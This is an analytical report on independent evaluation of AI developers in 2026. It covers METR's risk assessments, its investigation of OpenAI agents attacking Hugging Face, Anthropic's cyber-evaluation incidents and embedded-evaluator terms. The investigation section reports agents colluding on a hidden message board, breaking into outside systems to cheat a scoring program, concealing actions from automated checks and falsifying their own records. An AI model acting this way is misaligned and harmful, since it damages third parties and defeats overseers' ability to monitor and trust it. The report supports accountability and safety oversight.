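The second half of this conclusion puts an upper limit on the risk, which has been difficult to do with short evaluations of single models. METR says the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access allowed it to give this limit without the caveats needed in its earlier projects. It said this in a progress report to its supporters, where it had reason to present the project favourably, but the explanation is plausible. Whether a rogue deployment would survive depends as much on the company's monitoring and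 ability to respond as on the model, and METR could not have learned about the company's defences by testing the model alone.

METR also used evidence less affected by evaluation awareness, the problem that led Apollo Research to withhold an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. To judge what agents might attempt, it looked at incidents described in system cards, incidents that companies had reported to it privately, and cheating by agents during its own tests. It gave little weight to benchmarks designed to measure a model's tendencies or to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. A model has less reason to suspect it is being tested when it is doing ordinary work for the company's engineers.

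However, outsiders can't easily check how complete such records are. A company can report only the incidents it has noticed, and it decides which of those to pass on. METR also relied on company statements about technical matters, including assurances that developers had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Brundage and colleagues' warning about short audits therefore applies to this assessment, even though METR's access was unusually good.

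### A window tied to the calendar

Pre-release testing usually has to end by the model's launch. METR's assessment ended on a date set in its own plan, so a company that moved up a launch had no reason to cut the assessment short. METR could also study models that the companies were using internally and might not release for months. For assessing misalignment risk, METR considers repeated assessments of a company much more promising than the usual practice of examining one model when it is publicly released.

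METR also assessed all four companies over the same period. If an evaluator tests one company's model in February and another's in July, any difference between them may reflect five months of progress. The pilot avoided this problem, but the public gained little from that because METR tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Readers learned much more about the group than about which company had the weakest safeguards.

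METR's findings apply only to the models and safeguards in place that month. If a company had finished a much stronger model on 17 March, the assessment would not have covered it, and the company would have broken no rule. The evidence was already nine weeks old at publication, and METR expected agents to become substantially more able to sustain a rogue deployment in the coming months. By the time OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July, the report described models and monitoring from four months earlier.

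A pre-release evaluation can also go out of date, but it covers a named model that people may keep using for a long time. A calendar assessment describes a company whose models keep changing, so its value depends much more on repetition. If METR repeated the assessment every six months and again took nine weeks to publish, readers would be relying on evidence about eight months old just before each new report.

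Separating the assessment from a launch also removes a source of pressure on the company. Bad results before a release can embarrass a developer that goes ahead anyway, but these companies had nothing scheduled that depended on METR's conclusions in May. The assessment can inform a decision to slow down or add safeguards, though no one has to make that decision when the window ends.

### The silent exit

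Each company could withdraw for any reason, without the public being told, until it approved some of its non-public information for the report. This option lasted beyond the month of testing, so a company could let METR finish its work, read the private report, and then decide whether to remain in the public one.

METR says it made the offer because it needs strong working relationships with AI companies. Lawrence Chan described the same dependence in pre-release testing. METR does not take payment from the companies, so it depends on them mainly for access. A company would have lost little by refusing to join the pilot, but METR could not have examined that company's internal models without its consent.

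The silent exit was also arguably a reasonable way to get a first assessment started. The companies were agreeing to an untested process and couldn't know how much staff time it would take or what METR would want to publish. A company might also have feared that if it left for an innocent reason, such as a security problem, the public would take its departure as an admission. Four major developers took part, including Meta, for which the Future of Life Institute had found no comparable information on outside testing a few months earlier. METR doesn't say whether any of them would have refused without a silent exit.

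METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Concern for its relationships with the companies also affected smaller decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. It flagged redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it says was a subjective judgment. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and readers received no specific notice of those removals.

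A company's option to leave could influence the report even if no company used it. Until a company approved its facts, it could ask METR to remove one, and both sides knew that it could otherwise leave and withdraw them all. METR does not report that any company threatened to do this. Still, an evaluator would have good reason to drop a minor detail to keep a major company in the report, and several such concessions could make the public version noticeably milder than the private one.

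Readers also can't tell from a published report how many assessments companies abandoned. xAI, for instance, is not among the four participants, but its absence doesn't show whether METR never approached it, it declined, or it joined and later withdrew. There is no public evidence that any company left the pilot, but the terms would have kept a withdrawal secret.

The effect could be large if companies with bad results are more likely to leave. Suppose an evaluator assesses ten companies and privately finds serious problems at four, two of which then leave. The public reads about eight companies, two of them with serious problems, and concludes that the rate is 25% when it is 40%. If readers knew that two companies had left, they could work out that the true rate was between 20% and 40%, even without knowing the companies' names. The evaluator can't correct the error by analysing the remaining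 eight more carefully, because the missing information is about the two that left. Contracts can require public notice of withdrawals, which would address this.

### Whether METR has repeated the assessment

In May, METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. By 5 November it had published a follow-up at one company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's catalogue of past risk assessments lists two exercises, the pilot and one that ran from August to October. METR's list of updates to 5 November includes no announcement of a second round with all four companies, but the list is incomplete, since it omits the May report.

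In the autumn assessment, METR had more time and a narrower task, which was to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the work had begun earlier in the year and was separate from the company's newer arrangement for embedded evaluators.

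Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In the pilot, METR had said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The autumn assessment thus gave METR more time with one company but left the public less able to check the result. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the result harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

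METR has since proposed terms for future assessments, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. These terms would help people judge a published assessment, but they would not by themselves reveal that a company had stopped one before publication.

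## The six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

At the end of July 2026, METR went into OpenAI to study an attack by the company's own AI agents. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a model to exploit a weakness in software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how OpenAI's scoring program worked, so that they could cheat it. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and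 OpenAI realising that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

OpenAI and METR agreed to an investigation on 29 July, and it began that evening. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, who worked under contract to METR. They expected to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They published their report on 26 August.

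### The terms of access

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose these dates because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on the first, and the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the last. But virtually all the transcripts the investigators read date from 7 July or later, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Greenblatt's own summary of the work, gives 7 to 13 July as the period OpenAI defined. The investigators saw one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the affected system and erased the messages agents had left there. For the days in between, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing.

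The agreement excluded much related activity. OpenAI disclosed at Black Hat, a security conference, that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators could not examine either of these. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

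OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts to review within the agreed week, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and a copy of the main message board, which had 1.2 million entries. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for each dataset. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI let them use it without the safeguards that had at first obstructed their analysis. They couldn't run the internal research model that accounted for the other 95% or so. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

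The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimated to be worth roughly $400,000.

METR could publish the general scope and terms of the engagement, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI let METR publish at most 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought. The private report contained more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR also changed the emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the redactions flagged in the text.

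### How two days became six

The first visit ended at 10 pm on 31 July. The investigators had started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and they asked for more. OpenAI supplied another 200 or so, along with the full copy of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators told OpenAI that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data were and had very little time to examine the larger datasets.

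| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of sampled messages whose authors were in the data | What the investigators gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Roughly 30%, though nobody knew this yet | A first draft without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% | Approximate times for the agents' actions and a map of the kinds of message they sent |
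| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 99 of 100 | A chronology of the agents' joint projects and evidence of falsified records |

On 3 August, METR sent OpenAI a list of the data it would need to be sure that it had seen all the relevant activity. METR offered to continue without that data as long as it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying that the full data would take much longer to assemble.

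During the second visit, METR checked how much its transcripts were missing. It took 100 random messages from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI later repeated the check with about 300 messages and put the traceable share at roughly 30%. After four days on site, the investigators were therefore missing most of what the attackers had done. OpenAI then used a simple search to collect about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had, and invited the investigators back to study them.

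METR ran a similar check on the final dataset. This time, an AI agent traced 99 of 100 random messages to agents whose transcripts METR had. With one failure in 100, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 4.7% at 95% confidence, so few of the agents' messages can have come from outside the dataset, provided that the AI agent traced them correctly. Many transcripts had small gaps or broke off early, and METR estimated that the dataset covered a little over 90% of all activity on the board.

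The investigators' findings changed during the third visit, when they discovered that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was part of an agent's name. They had thought it was a phase of one of the agents' projects. The original two days were plainly too few, since the team still misunderstood such a basic term after four.

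OpenAI deserves credit for offering the extra time, and METR praised its staff for being forthcoming. METR's drafts probably also helped it get that time. OpenAI's last invitation was meant to address a gap that METR had described in its second draft, and a developer that dislikes having such a gap reported has a reason to supply the missing data. But METR had no right to return. If OpenAI had not invited it a third time, METR would have been left with transcripts covering about 30% of the activity and might never have learned about the falsified records.

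Getting the time in instalments also made it less useful. The investigators planned each visit without knowing whether there would be another, and they did much of their writing off site, where they couldn't check the evidence. In a footnote, they say they couldn't confirm which agent had given a particular order because they were off site when they added the anecdote. They never repeated some of the early experiments on the full dataset. If they had been promised six days from the start, they could have insisted on complete data before starting most of the analysis.

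### Leaving the reading to AI agents

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens each, the whole set would contain 2.6 billion tokens, or about two billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 70 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI raised the usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. At the highest limit, the agents could in principle read the entire hypothetical set in under seven minutes. METR says it could not have done a similar investigation in that time without AI.

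However, the investigators found these agents often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The agent that analysed the case didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second agent to review the analysis, and it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

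GPT-5.6 Sol had a more troubling flaw as an investigator because copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying, but couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled investigators, and was not confident of noticing if it had. The finding that the attackers rarely tried to deceive humans depends heavily on this model's searches. METR doesn't say whether it could have used another developer's model.

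The AI agents also wrote well over a thousand pages, more than the investigators could read. The pages were often hard to follow and failed to highlight the most important findings. METR ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour. The investigators say they didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of these searches, which covered large joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks. The higher usage limits didn't solve this, because three people still had to decide which findings to believe.

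METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. It is therefore less confident in its account of this incident than in its accounts of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

### Which questions the investigation could answer

METR published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before the agreement. According to The Decoder, the proposal covers two groups of questions. The first concerns what the agents did and why, including whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The second concerns root causes, such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would work. To answer the second group of questions, investigators would search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough version, they would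 also run ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

METR's agreement with OpenAI covered the first six questions in the table below and left out the last three.

| Question | Result after six days |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | One internal research model (about 95% of agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) |
| What instructions did they have? | ExploitGym tasks that specified which weakness to exploit, and later requests from other agents |
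| What did they do, and in what order? | A detailed sequence for 7 to 13 July |
| What was their reasoning? | An account based on their chains of thought, mostly selected and summarised by AI |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks and rarely from people, as far as METR could tell |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, in projects that involved hundreds of agents |
| Was the incident part of a broader pattern? | Out of scope |
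| Would they have done something more harmful in other circumstances? | Out of scope |
| How did training produce the behaviour, and how could the developer correct it? | Out of scope |

OpenAI added a seventh question, whether ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR found that it had. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way, and an agent with an impossible task has a strong incentive to look for a way to cheat. The finding is useful, but the seventh question was the only one about the causes of the misbehaviour, and questions about how OpenAI had trained the models were out of bounds.

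More days on the same terms would have improved METR's answers to the first six questions. The investigators could have checked more of the AI agents' work and read the three neglected analyses. Answering the other three questions would have required different access as well as more time. For example, the investigators would have had to run the main model to find out whether it would have done something worse.

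### Whether the inquiry was independent

Critics objected that OpenAI had chosen the dates, restricted the questions, selected the early data and kept the power to edit the result. OpenAI could also leave METR out of the next investigation if it disliked this one. In their view, OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent inquiry without submitting to one. Some wanted a law requiring companies to admit outside investigators after a serious enough incident.

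METR acknowledges that its investigators worried a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. METR described similar pressure in its assessment of four companies, but the pressure was probably stronger in this investigation because OpenAI controlled all the evidence and was the only company the outcome could embarrass.

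The reply to the critics, which METR makes in its proposal, is that a narrow inquiry can give the public basic facts early. METR published its findings four weeks after it began work and about six weeks after the attack ended, on the same day that OpenAI published its own account. Without METR, the public would have had only OpenAI's version of what the agents were trying to do. A full investigation might have taken months, and other developers needed to know sooner that agents could organise themselves on this scale.

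This is a good argument for establishing quickly what happened, but a weaker one for establishing quickly why, as Anthropic's handling of its own incidents shows. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cyber evaluations. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly reasoned that they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published six weeks later, withdrew that explanation. By then the company had rerun its models from various points in the transcripts and altered the evidence they saw. When it made clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model's behaviour did not meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning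 and recklessness. It says its wish to disclose them promptly had constrained the first analysis.

METR could not run the same experiment on the main model in the Hugging Face attack. It had to infer the agents' motives largely from their written reasoning, the kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic in July. METR's timeline is therefore more reliable than its account of the agents' motives.

The investigation was an outside study of some agents' behaviour on terms that OpenAI controlled, and the critics are right that it was not an independent inquiry into the company. METR was open about most of those terms. Such a study is useful as a first stage, but the argument for speed depends on somebody doing the slower work later. Some of that work has followed. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for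 monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. That testing is relevant to the safeguards left out in July. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside assessors. No outsider has yet published an account of how training produced the behaviour behind the attack.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic offered METR much more time. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it was planning an independent review with METR, and by 9 September the two had signed an agreement. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, and the two can agree to extend it. METR gets wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

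Eight weeks falls within METR's estimate of how long a full investigation takes. The incidents involve far less material than the attack on Hugging Face. The seven runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours and involved a single model acting alone. METR's investigators should be able to read much of this material themselves, although they may also have to search a much larger body of transcripts for similar behaviour.

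An outside request for complete records can evidently be useful even before anyone outside has read them. Anthropic had found three break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, before METR's investigation was under way, Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR when it noticed a group that the scan had missed, which included a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. METR will investigate all four break-ins.

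Anthropic says it intends to give METR "as much time as it deems necessary". That is a better starting point than two days, but Anthropic could still refuse an extension, since both parties must consent to one. In its summary of the agreement, Anthropic also doesn't state whether it may end access early or what it may redact.

If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November. Up to 5 November, METR's list of updates, which is incomplete, shows no report on the incidents. METR's 5 November assessment of Anthropic's research is a separate piece of work, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

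The agreement does not appear to cover the incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during UK AISI's testing. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, alongside a separate report by UK AISI. UK AISI is independent of Anthropic, but it ran the test and deliberately gave the model internet access, so it was partly investigating the consequences of its own decisions.

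## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As the first step, he wanted companies to let independent evaluators work inside them, and he pledged that Anthropic would do so. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same pledge for his company that day. Independent evaluators who work inside a company are usually called embedded evaluators.

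Both companies compared the evaluators' access to an employee's. That comparison is partly a promise about time, because employees keep their access after a model's launch and don't have to finish examining it by a set date. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, understood Altman to have committed to "continued" access, according to a statement that thezvi reproduces. By late November, Anthropic had come fairly close to keeping its pledge with one evaluator, while OpenAI had arranged several narrower assessments, at least two of them with fixed terms.

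### The published terms

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving METR employee-like access. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR and Apollo Research had tested OpenAI's models before. The other two were Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour and builds tools for doing so, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Transluce had published its own terms on 13 November, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

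The table compares the four arrangements with the most public detail. The Apollo entries are based on descriptions of its announcement by thezvi and in Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). "Not reported" means the term doesn't appear in press or blog accounts, though the contract may contain it.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
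|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks from early December | Not reported |
| Renewal | Not reported | Not reported | About eight more weeks intended in early 2027 | A second assessment, if both agree on its scope |
| Early termination | Not reported | Not reported | Not in the published terms | Not reported |
| People | Six | Six | Number not stated; OpenAI approves them | Not reported |
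| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use | Agreed models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run |
| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff on a list that OpenAI approves | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Not reported |
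| Payment | METR planned to use its own funds | Not reported | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Not reported |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | Transluce controls the text, but can't publish results on internal-only models | Allowed after redaction |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may dispute cuts publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |

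The largest gap in the published terms is early termination. Transluce's list is otherwise thorough, covering pay, staff selection and a procedure for disputes, but it omits who may end the pilot early and how much notice they must give. Accounts of the other arrangements omit this too. The parties may have agreed on notice periods without publicising them. If not, even the four months promised to Apollo aren't guaranteed.

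### METR's placement at Anthropic

NDTV reports that the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An evaluator who can ask an engineer in person what a log file means will lose much less of a limited access period than one who has to submit a written question.

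METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of its architecture because the evaluators may also work with other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. It has also separated the six evaluators from the rest of METR, so METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means the evaluators can't simply pass a difficult finding to METR's other experts.

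The placement appears to have no end date. NDTV, Clubic and UA.News don't report one, and Anthropic would probably have announced one if it existed, since it stated an initial term of eight weeks for METR's separate investigation of its cybersecurity incidents. However, Anthropic may also be able to end the access at any time. METR has a right to access only if the binding agreements that Clubic mentions restrict Anthropic as well as METR, and the public details of those agreements concern METR's duties.

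Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. He said they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal reviews, training documents and incident reports, and would still leave something unread. Krell sells security services and may favour larger audits, but his argument is supported by METR's experience at OpenAI, where three investigators had more analysis of a single incident than they could read. An indefinite placement helps only if the evaluators can read material faster than the company produces it.

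### How long METR takes to review a risk report

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work for about a year before the placement. Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its current models is acceptably low, and METR checks the argument. METR published reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report on 20 October, covering misalignment in high-stakes settings, and on 5 November, covering the automation of AI research.

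The first review appeared seven weeks after the end of August, and the second more than nine weeks after. METR published its review of the automation section of the February 2026 report on 8 May, almost ten weeks after the end of February. These intervals don't measure the work involved, since METR may have seen drafts earlier and its reviewers had other projects. Still, a careful outside review of one section of a report has taken about two months to reach the public.

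For its February review, METR read a version of the report containing five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one, along with a draft of the company's internal review. It also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, so METR wrote an updated review to cover them and promised another if the final wording affected its opinions. Reviewing a document can therefore run past its planned end even when everyone cooperates, because someone has to check the changes made in response to criticism.

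Being inside the company should shorten some of this. A resident evaluator can look up many of the answers instead of asking for them, and can read a risk report in draft. There is little evidence of this yet. METR's first review of the August report came out only five days after Anthropic announced the placement, so METR had probably done most of the work under the older arrangement.

### Anthropic's other evaluators

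Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which differ in what evaluators can see and what they can publish.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Known evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Requires Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators may publicly dispute redactions | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

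SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. It is sensible for a company to start with a small project before sharing its most sensitive files. But SecureBio is doing the review knowing that Anthropic will then decide whether to expand its role, and until then Anthropic can stop it from publishing. The arrangement would be less awkward if Anthropic committed in advance to criteria for expanding an evaluator's role, such as good security and technical competence, that didn't depend on the evaluator's conclusions.

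Anthropic's other partner is the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will try to provoke harmful behaviour from Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. When Anthropic announced the partnership on 18 September, it said that embedded evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's", could observe models during training and could speak directly to staff. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic also said the details were still being worked out. A month later, Anthropic said that every partnership except METR's was at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

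Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this capacity over five years. Earlier outside testing involved far less money and far shorter periods, and a company that hires staff for a five-year programme will find it harder to abandon after a bad month. But the planned investment doesn't entitle Faculty to see any particular model, and neither company has published a minimum period of access.

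### Who pays, and who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic justified this by the urgency of the work and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. In its October post, Anthropic said that evaluators need, among other things, to be independent, meaning that they hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. A large contract makes such dependence hard to avoid. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's money, but the people doing the evaluations might lose their jobs.

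On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and nobody should pay or reward the evaluator according to its findings. A fixed fee for Faculty's work would meet the condition on pay. The condition on other business is harder to meet for a company like Accenture, which is paid to help businesses and governments adopt AI, especially if it has or wants large contracts involving Anthropic's products.

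METR has avoided the problem of fees. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it entered the talks with Anthropic intending to use its own money. It can afford to, since in August it said it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, nevertheless questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Disclosing those ties would help readers judge the objection, but removing them would be harder than declining a fee, because many people with the necessary expertise have worked with or alongside the developers.

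Anthropic and OpenAI choose every evaluator in the table, whoever pays. They can therefore favour evaluators whose methods they like, without asking anyone to change a conclusion. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, warned of a related problem when he welcomed the pledges, saying that a handful of entities should not control oversight. Anthropic says it wants several evaluators working at once, and that its arrangement with Accenture is not exclusive on either side. Using several evaluators would spread the work, but Anthropic would still choose them.

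### The dispute over publication

In the weeks before Anthropic's October announcement, both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting carried by NDTV. One person familiar with Anthropic's negotiations said the company had since become more open.

The conflict is hard to avoid because the same facts often matter for both safety and competition. A company's training data and the amount of computing power it uses for training may help explain why a model misbehaves, but would also be useful to a rival. Anthropic gives this as a reason for having embedded evaluators. It can't publish such information, so it wants outsiders to read it and tell the public what they conclude.

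METR's terms follow from this reasoning. Anthropic can't veto its findings about risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly that a redaction was excessive, without revealing what was cut. This is a considerable improvement on Anthropic's first tier, though how much readers gain depends on how broad the categories are. In METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's research, published in November, Anthropic removed most of what METR considered the most informative evidence. Under the new terms METR could object to cuts like these, but Anthropic would still decide what readers see.

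### What OpenAI agreed with each assessor

OpenAI divided the work among four organisations, which it calls assessors. Apollo's assessment has the clearest structure. Six people will work within the company for four months to test four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring subversion out.
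- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Apollo will assess these claims in two stages and publish a report on each stage. The first will cover training incentives, and the second will cover the other three claims. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, and behaviour that its monitoring systems flagged.

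A team of six has about 500 working days over four months, whereas the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had 18 on site. Apollo should therefore be able to build new experiments when a model recognises the old ones, which it said it couldn't do quickly for Claude Opus 4.6. However, OpenAI has limited Apollo's access to agreed models, periods and questions, and may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. These grounds are broad, although OpenAI has promised not to withhold facts merely because they look bad. Apollo will also list the questions it couldn't assess, so readers should be able to see how far OpenAI used these exceptions.

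Transluce has the smaller task of examining whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developer wanted. Its staff will use some of their own tests and tools on a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also read a large number of transcripts and some of the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more access as they go, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

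Holidays may shorten the six weeks. If the period began on Monday 7 December, it would end in mid-January and include 28 working days, excluding Christmas and New Year's Day. If OpenAI's staff were also away between the two holidays, 24 would be left. If OpenAI then took a week to answer a request for more data, about a fifth of the working time would pass before Transluce could use the reply.

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This gap in public reporting is unfortunate because a dangerous model can do harm inside the company long before its release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in an internal model, the public might read a favourable report on the released models and never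 learn about the missed deception.

Goodfire's work is less like an audit. It will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own software to watch models during training, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help fix them. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public can't rely on it to assess the company.

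### METR's October proposal and its narrower task

In October, METR proposed a way to assess the alignment of a developer's unreleased models. Outside researchers would broadly survey how the developer's agents misbehave, to establish the worst the agents might plausibly do. The researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack.

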